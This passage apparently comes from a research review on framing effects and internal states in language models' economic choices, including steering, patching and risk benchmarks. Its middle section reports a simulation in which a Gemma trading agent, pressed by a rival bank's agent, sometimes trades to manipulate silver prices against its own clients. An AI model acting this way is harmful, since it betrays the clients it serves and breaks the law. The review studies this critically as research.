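The controls show that the contents of the state matter. Median similarity to the original reply, where 1 means identical, was 0.88 after the swap, 0.66 after replacing the state with zeros, and 0.62 after using a random state from the same layer. But these controls don't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the question. A better control would copy the state from another wording of the same instruction, with the question unchanged. If accuracy rose as much, the instruction would not be responsible.

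Placing the token between the instruction and the question would be even cleaner, because its state then couldn't contain anything about the question. The researchers tried this position and one before the answer options, but over 95% of the outputs were incoherent or unusable.

### A trader with a persuasive counterparty

In many real uses, language models make a long series of decisions, and early choices can affect later ones. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) tested framing in a simulation based on court records about silver price manipulation. Gemma 3 12B plays a silver trader at Deutsche Bank, and another agent, representing UBS, sends it messages based on real chats from 2007 to 2013.

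On five trading days, the agent receives a market update every 15 minutes and can buy, sell or hold. It can also see its clients' stop-loss orders, which execute automatically once the price reaches a set level. UBS asks it six times to help push the price, which could trigger these orders and cost the clients money. Margolin counts the agent as complying if it trades in the direction UBS requested, whatever reasons it gives.

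UBS's messages come in five versions throughout the episode. The table gives the version of the first request and the results for all six requests across ten episodes.

| Wording | Added to "Can you help me push silver down?" | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 6 of 60 (10%) |
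| Blame | A similar loss sentence, plus "you're the one I need to change that" | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Credit | The gain sentence, plus "your weight makes that happen" | 11 of 60 (18%) |

The loss and gain wordings nearly frame the same situation, since each describes one side of the same bet on the price. The blame and credit wordings also imply that the outcome depends on the agent. The two loss versions combined raised the rate of going along by 15 points over the two gain versions, with a standard error of 4.7. Margolin planned this experiment in advance, so the result is fairly strong for this model. Ministral 3 14B showed no clear effect, going along with 27% of requests under neutral wording and 13% to 33% under the others, but it was tested on only five episodes per wording.

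### The injected state at one decision and over an episode

Margolin then recorded the difference between Gemma's internal state after a blame message and after a neutral message at the same moment, and added this difference while the agent read neutral words. At one saved decision, the agent sold into the clients' orders in 6 or 7 of 10 replies with the difference added, compared with 1 of 10 with nothing added and none with a random direction added.

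At the two January requests, where the agent complied most often, Margolin measured the probability of an order in UBS's direction. The injected state raised it from 36.1% to 50.3%, while the blame words raised it to 47.6%. The state's effect was therefore about 120% as large as the words' effect.

When Margolin added the state throughout whole episodes, the agent went along with 13% of requests, compared with 5% when nothing was added and 33% with the blame words. The state worked about as well as the words at single decisions but had less than a third of their effect over an episode.

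Both results are uncertain. Margolin describes the test as exploratory and chose layer 16 after trying 20 layers, and the best of 20 noisy results tends to look better than it would in a repeat. In a related search that used other states at January requests, even random vectors moved the same probability by up to 20 points, more than the 14 points here. The probability is also a poor guide to actual trades. It starts at 36% under neutral wording, but the neutral agents went along with only 3 of 60 requests.

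The whole-episode result comes from five episodes per arm, so 13% is 4 out of 30 requests. Treating the requests as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31%, but requests within an episode are related, so the true uncertainty is greater. The result is consistent with the state having no effect over an episode, or nearly the full effect of the words.

There is still good reason to expect a difference. In another test, Margolin changed the earlier conversation and the latest request separately and measured the probability that the model would comply with the request.

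| Earlier conversation | Latest request | Probability of going along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 18.3% |
| Neutral | Blame | 26.6% |
| Blame | Neutral | 44.5% |
| Blame | Blame | 54.3% |

The earlier conversation contributes about three times as much as the latest message. An injected state can influence each decision, but the agent keeps rereading a conversation in which UBS's messages are neutral. Injecting the state from one message might therefore reproduce that message's effect but not the effect of the whole conversation.

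The agent's own earlier replies are part of that record. When Margolin replaced them with scripted replies agreeing with UBS, the probability that the agent went along rose by 14.6 points. This fits the character explanation, because a trader who has agreed many times seems likely to agree again. But showing the agent the real Deutsche Bank trader's messages as its own did not clearly change its trades, so a cooperative past isn't enough by itself.

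In a test that Margolin specified in advance, adding the difference between loss and neutral messages at layer 12 was expected to make the agent more willing to go along. Instead, it lowered the probability of going along by 6.4 points relative to random directions, and subtracting it from loss-framed runs raised that probability by 9.2 points. Both effects were statistically significant. The test used a different frame and layer from the exploratory one, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the planned test deserves more weight. Its result is also harder to dismiss than the null result for realized losses, because the steering changed the choice.

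Injecting other emotional states can have the same effect as the successful injection. Margolin had the model read long lists of phrases about loss, gain, blame or credit, and extracted a state from each list. The directions of these four states were almost unrelated to that of the state left by UBS's loss requests. Yet at one saved decision, the agent sold in 37 of 40 replies with these states injected, compared with 1 of 10 with no injection and none of 10 with a random direction. The four states worked about equally well. So even if injecting the blame message's state raises cooperation at a single decision, the cause may be a general response to emotional text rather than to blame in particular.

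The states from the loss and blame lists produced cooperation at a single decision, but over whole episodes the agent refused all 60 requests in words, calling them collusion, manipulation or a crime. The difference may arise because the agent's earlier refusals become part of the record.

Under the trained-norm explanation, loss wording makes the agent less likely to apply the rule against market manipulation. When Margolin asked the model directly whether a request was manipulation, the probability of "Yes" fell from 26.8% under neutral wording to between 11.6% and 14.6% under the other wordings. But gain wording lowered it about as much as loss wording did, while having little effect on trades. The probability was also nearly the same whether the agent had complied (16.2%) or not (15.7%). A weaker ability to recognize manipulation is therefore unlikely to explain why loss wording affects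 trades more than gain wording does.

### Removing framing directions

Researchers can also look for a frame's internal state by removing it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called Fragile to measure how often rewording reverses a decision, then designed a repair. The benchmark contains 24,070 choices between two options, taken from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. It rewords them in three ways:

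- Value wording retells the scenario to emphasize a value such as security or care for others.
- Time wording describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant.
- Vivid wording turns one option into a scene with concrete action.

The paper reports that the model changed its answer in an average of 28.6% of cases, which matches the overall flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B. The flip rates for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were 21.9% and 32.3%.

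Ordinary paraphrases also change answers, so many of these flips have little to do with framing. Averaged over the three models, value wording flipped 41% of answers and time wording 30%, compared with about 20% for paraphrases in each case. Vivid wording flipped 13%, slightly fewer than paraphrases did.

Some rewordings also change the facts. In one example that received full marks for quality, sacrificing a child in the original scenario would prevent a disaster that might end civilization. The reworded version adds that this is the only way to prevent it. In another example, an option to fund a community's immediate needs becomes an option to fund its enduring needs. A model could reasonably change its answer in either case.

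Several attempts to make the models more consistent made them less consistent. Telling them to evaluate the options objectively raised the flip rate to 50.7% in Llama, 52.3% in Mistral and 53.1% in Qwen. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to framing, but the instruction may instead have made the answers erratic. Answers picked at random from two options would flip half the time, and the flip rate was close to 50% for all three kinds of wording, even though their original effects were very different.

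Their own method, called VALIGN, has three parts. It adds a system prompt that tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. It then pushes the final token's state along a "value" direction, which the researchers extract by asking the model what values guide its decisions. Finally, it removes the state's components along four directions in which time and vivid wording change the activations most:

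h′ = h + αŵ − Σᵢ [(h + αŵ)·v̂ᵢ] v̂ᵢ

Here h is the original state, ŵ is the value direction, α is the strength of the push, and v̂₁ to v̂₄ are the framing directions. All the directions have length 1. After the calculation, the state at that layer and token has no component along any of the four framing directions, whichever wording the model has read.

The full method lowered the flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral, and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. The next table shows results for the separate parts of the method in Llama. The prompt-only result comes from a separate test that used a generic instruction of the same kind.

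| Parts in use | Value wording | Time wording | Vivid wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Prompt | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Prompt and removal | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Prompt and push | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Push and removal | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| All three | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

### What a successful repair shows about the cause

The best evidence that the removed directions carry a frame comes from time wording in Llama, where removing them with the prompt already in place lowered the flip rate from 21.2% to 12.5%. Removal didn't lower the flip rate for vivid wording, even though the researchers had built the directions partly from vivid prompts.

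The prompt achieves much of the repair without editing the activations. In Qwen, it lowered the overall flip rate to 22.0%, almost as far as the full method did. This is little evidence about the cause, because an instruction to ignore urgency could work whether urgency normally changes a stored value, triggers a norm, favors certain words or suggests an impatient character.

The push along the value direction is also hard to interpret. It greatly reduced flips under value wording, but without the removal step it made flips under the other two kinds of wording more common than with no repair. Because the method applies the same push to every prompt, a push that favors one answer strongly enough will make the model give that answer under both wordings. The flip rate will then fall even if the wording still affects the model's internal state.

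Adding random noise to Qwen's activations cut the flip rate under time wording from 37.9% to 26.7%, although it raised the rate overall. So a lower flip rate is not enough to show that an intervention removed the frame. The repaired model should also still change its answer when the facts change, and removing four other directions that vary as much across prompts should lower the flip rate less.

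For time wording in Llama, researchers could also run the repair in reverse. They would save the components they remove from the reworded prompt, add them to the original prompt, and check whether the decision shifts as it does with the rewording. That shift would show that adding the components can produce the framing effect, just as removing them reduces it. If the decision didn't shift this way, the removal may have worked by making the model less sensitive to the prompt in general.

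## Reasoning models: whether written reasoning carries the choice

Most researchers who have looked inside models making economic choices asked for an immediate answer, often a single letter or number. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, which can run to thousands of words. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. A frame can therefore affect the choice by changing what the model writes or by acting directly on the final answer.

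### Two groups of models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that models fall into two groups, one for reasoning models and one for conversational ones. They gave 20 models and 360 people choices between three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

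Each pair appeared once as gains and once as losses, giving six questions with stated odds. Another 48 questions replaced the odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Ge and colleagues asked all 54 questions in both option orders and with each of three requests (no explanation, one sentence, or a brief mathematical explanation), making 324 prompts per model.

Among the leading models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed the reasoning group, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 formed the conversational group. Choices correlated above 0.8 within each group but typically at about 0.6 or less between them. The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models. Neither group's choices closely resembled people's. The highest correlation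 with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Changing the order of the options or asking for an explanation had little effect on most reasoning models but affected conversational models considerably. Replacing the odds with past payoffs also moved the leading conversational models much further from choosing by expected payoff than it moved the leading reasoning models.

The result for gains and losses needs more care. Ge and colleagues measure consistency as

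1 − average of |P(A, gains) − (1 − P(A, losses))|

where P(A) is the probability of choosing option A. Take the second pair, with the gamble as option A. An agent that maximizes expected payoff takes the gamble for gains and avoids it for losses, which gives a perfect score of 1. But someone who takes the sure gain and gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, also scores 1. Someone who always takes the certain option scores 0.

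The measure therefore can't detect the classic human switch between gains and losses. This may be why people scored better than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. Turning a gain into a loss also changes the outcome, so the two versions aren't the same problem framed differently. The finding for reasoning models is more secure, because their choices closely match expected payoff in both versions.

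### What reasoning training changes

Ge and colleagues compared pairs of related open models, and they attribute the division mainly to training for mathematical reasoning. They fitted a formula in which β measures how strongly a model's choices follow differences in utility. For losses with stated odds, β was 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, meaning its choices were almost random, and 403 in the model's mathematical version. In Olmo 3 7B, β was 121 in the conversational version and 1,000, the highest value allowed, in the reasoning version.

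The later stages of post-training had no systematic effect in the Olmo models. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that the difference may arise in the first stage, when a model learns from example answers. But according to their appendix, the conversational Olmo model started from the checkpoint the reasoning version had reached after that stage. That checkpoint already followed expected payoff closely on questions with stated odds, so the conversational model must have received the reasoning training and then stopped following expected payoff as closely. The habit of working through a problem before answering may matter as much as the mathematics a model has learned. Testing one model with written reasoning turned on and off would separate the two effects.

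The requests for explanations don't settle whether written reasoning affects the choice, because the prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. If a conversational model wrote the letter first, its explanation came too late to affect the choice. Asking for a one-sentence explanation nevertheless brought most conversational models closer to choosing by expected payoff, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The request itself may have changed how the model chose.

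### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning could compute its choice or justify one it has already made internally. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) uses activation patching to distinguish these possibilities.

1. Run the model on a question followed by reasoning, and record the log-probability of a reference answer.
2. Run it on the question without the reasoning, and save the activations.
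3. At one layer, replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with the saved ones, and measure how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop D_r.
4. Do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, and average over several draws. Call this drop D_c.

The score for that layer is

max(0, D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c)

Very small drops count as zero. Suppose patching the reasoning tokens lowers the answer's probability from 80% to 44%, while patching the control tokens lowers it to 65%. The drops in log probability are about 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is about 0.5. A score of 0 means the reasoning tokens mattered no more than the control tokens.

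Sathyanarayanan and colleagues first tested models on 20 yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model trained for reasoning, averaged a score of 0.082 across its layers. Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, scored 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored 0. On 20 math problems, DialoGPT-large, an older chat model, averaged about 0.37, although it scored 0 on five of the problems.

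The low scores are weak evidence that models ignore their reasoning because, as the paper acknowledges, later tokens may have copied the useful information at an earlier layer. The scores were also close to zero on ten questions about common misconceptions, but those prompts contained no reasoning, only the phrase "Let's think step by step".

The patch could supply the answer it is meant to remove. The prompt without reasoning ends with the answer, and the researchers match tokens by position, so some of the activations they place over the reasoning may come from that answer. The controls are also weak, because many control tokens belong to the question, which opens both prompts. A model that reads from left to right has the same activations there in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing.

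Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, patched activations in the opposite direction, from written reasoning into a prompt that asked for only the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks and saved late-layer activations at each reasoning token. They then placed these activations, one at a time, at the last token of the answer-only prompt. On average, 17% of Llama's saved activations and 28% of Qwen's produced the correct answer.

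For each question, they combined the activations that worked and the ones that failed into a direction, then rotated the final activation onto it before the model answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% it achieved by reasoning, and it wrote an average of 19 tokens instead of 197.

But Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to sort the activations, so a model without those answers could not reach 85% this way. A direction averaged over all of a task's questions brought no improvement, which suggests that each direction carries information about its own question, possibly the answer. The experiment shows that one activation from the reasoning can be enough to determine an answer, but not that the model needed to write the reasoning.

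None of these tasks involves an economic choice, and nobody seems to have run such a test on one. A choice between gambles may have no correct answer, but researchers could use the model's own final choice as the reference. They would copy the activation from each point in the reasoning into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer, then record the logit gap. If activations from the first sentence already favor the final choice, the rest of the reasoning probably justifies a choice already made. If the gap changes only once the model compares expected values, the calculation probably affects the choice.

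### The St. Petersburg game

Changing a problem so that a calculation gives a different answer is another way to test whether the model relies on that calculation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, did this with the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is infinite:

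½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

People nevertheless offer only small sums to play. Most of the 28 models Huang and colleagues tested did the same. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite amount, with a median of $10.

The researchers then ended the game after 20 flips, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars if none landed heads. The expected payoff of this version is $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid exactly that. But the shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody should bid more for it than for the original. If a model bids $10 for the original and $21 for the shortened version, the two bids can't both come from one consistent stored value.

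The models may have relied on a calculation when it gave a usable number and on something else when it gave infinity. They could have recalled the small amounts people offer, which are a well-known part of the paradox. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off and had to reply with only a number. Many of them apparently found the $21 without writing out the calculation.

In another version, the models had to state the expected value before bidding. Huang and colleagues had excluded models that couldn't calculate it, yet 23 of the 28 gave a finite bid for the original game. With this step, the median bid rose from $10 to $20, but at a temperature of zero it fell from $20 to $10. A model can therefore write that the game's expected value is infinite and then bid $20.

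The calculation did seem to matter when a model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, so that it could pay at most $100 per game. The number of models that bid this maximum rose from 13 to 22 when they calculated the expected value first. So the same written step can change a model's choice in one problem without determining it in another.

The study offers little support for the character explanation. When the prompt gave the model a low-paid job sorting farm produce, a middle-income job as a nurse or a well-paid job as a computer systems manager, only 6 of the 28 models bid more at each step up in income. Huang and colleagues count this pattern as human-like, but they based their categories on earlier research and didn't ask people the same questions.

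### How current models choose between gambles

Two studies from late 2026 found that many newer models follow expected value closely. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, from October, five of the nine post-trained models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two options had the same expected value, most models preferred the sure one.

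In the same study, the nine models rated how good or bad each outcome would feel. Eight generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses when they judged one outcome at a time, but this asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices. Formulas based on these ratings didn't reliably explain the choices better than formulas based on money. A model's description of how much an outcome matters is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what drives its choice.

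*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game points and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The estimated sure amount at which a model was indifferent rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, an estimate of about 9.5 means that the model gambles when offered 9 but takes a sure 10. Such a model maximizes expected value and breaks the tie at 10 in favor of the sure option.

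In the most detailed test, wording had almost no effect on three of the four leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and separately added 31 sentences, such as one stating that a financial advisor would review the answer. With the most variable fifth of the versions excluded, the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by at most 0.004 points, while Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9. The test's one-point steps could still hide small changes in the logit gap.

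This stability may not extend to the $50 and $100 prompts, where both options have an expected value of $50. If a model calculates expected value, the options tie, and the frame could still affect which one it chooses. The rewording test included only gains, so it can't show whether it does.

Older models could calculate expected value, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why newer models follow it more closely. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and used two other models to classify the written explanations. They examined 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. Outside the GLM family, arithmetic errors accounted for no more than 5% of them.

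Older models more often followed the story instead of the expected value. Among replies that did follow expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. As in the St. Petersburg game, a model can write down the relevant number without acting on it. But the explanations may not reflect what caused the choices, as Mikaelson and colleagues also warn.

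Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the newer models. When asked to invest a teachers' pension fund, it noted that the riskier fund had the higher expected return but chose the safer one, citing its duty to the beneficiaries. In the game with points, it was indifferent at 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. Both results fit the trained-norm explanation. Researchers could test whether the stated duty affects the choice by deleting it from the reasoning and having the model answer again.

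Even the steadiest models don't always choose by expected value alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid one worth $10 million on average, even though the prompt stated the expected value.

The order of the options still mattered a great deal for Claude Opus 5.5. It refused to answer a question about its own autonomy on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. A safety filter produced these refusals, so they may be weak evidence of how the model itself weighs the options.

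### The models that researchers can open

Nearly all the internal evidence about economic choices comes from small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that answer without reasoning in writing first. The strongest models reason at length, and outside researchers can't read or edit their activations. Anthropic's researchers have studied emotion directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders can't repeat that study on the same model.

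Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were the most sensitive to presentation, so a circuit found in one of them may explain an effect that reasoning models barely show. That circuit may also leave out any influence that passes through written reasoning.

Open reasoning models could help close this gap. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think behave like the leading reasoning models when the odds are stated, and researchers can download and edit both. A useful first step would be to measure how much of a framing effect passes through the reasoning. If r is a possible reasoning text,

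P(gamble | frame) = Σᵣ P(r | frame) × P(gamble | frame, r)

A frame can change the first factor, the chance that the model writes that text, or the second, the chance that it then gambles.

Suppose a model gambles 30% of the time in the gain frame and 60% in the loss frame. Researchers paste its gain-frame reasoning into the loss prompt and ask for the final choice. If it now gambles 35% of the time, the reasoning text accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gap, and the next step is to look inside the model at the point where the gain-frame and loss-frame reasoning first differ. If it still gambles 55% of the time, the frame mostly affects the final answer directly, and the methods developed for immediate answers should be more useful.

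The pasted reasoning would need neutral wording, because reasoning about receiving $50 would contradict a prompt about losing $50, and the contradiction itself could change the choice.
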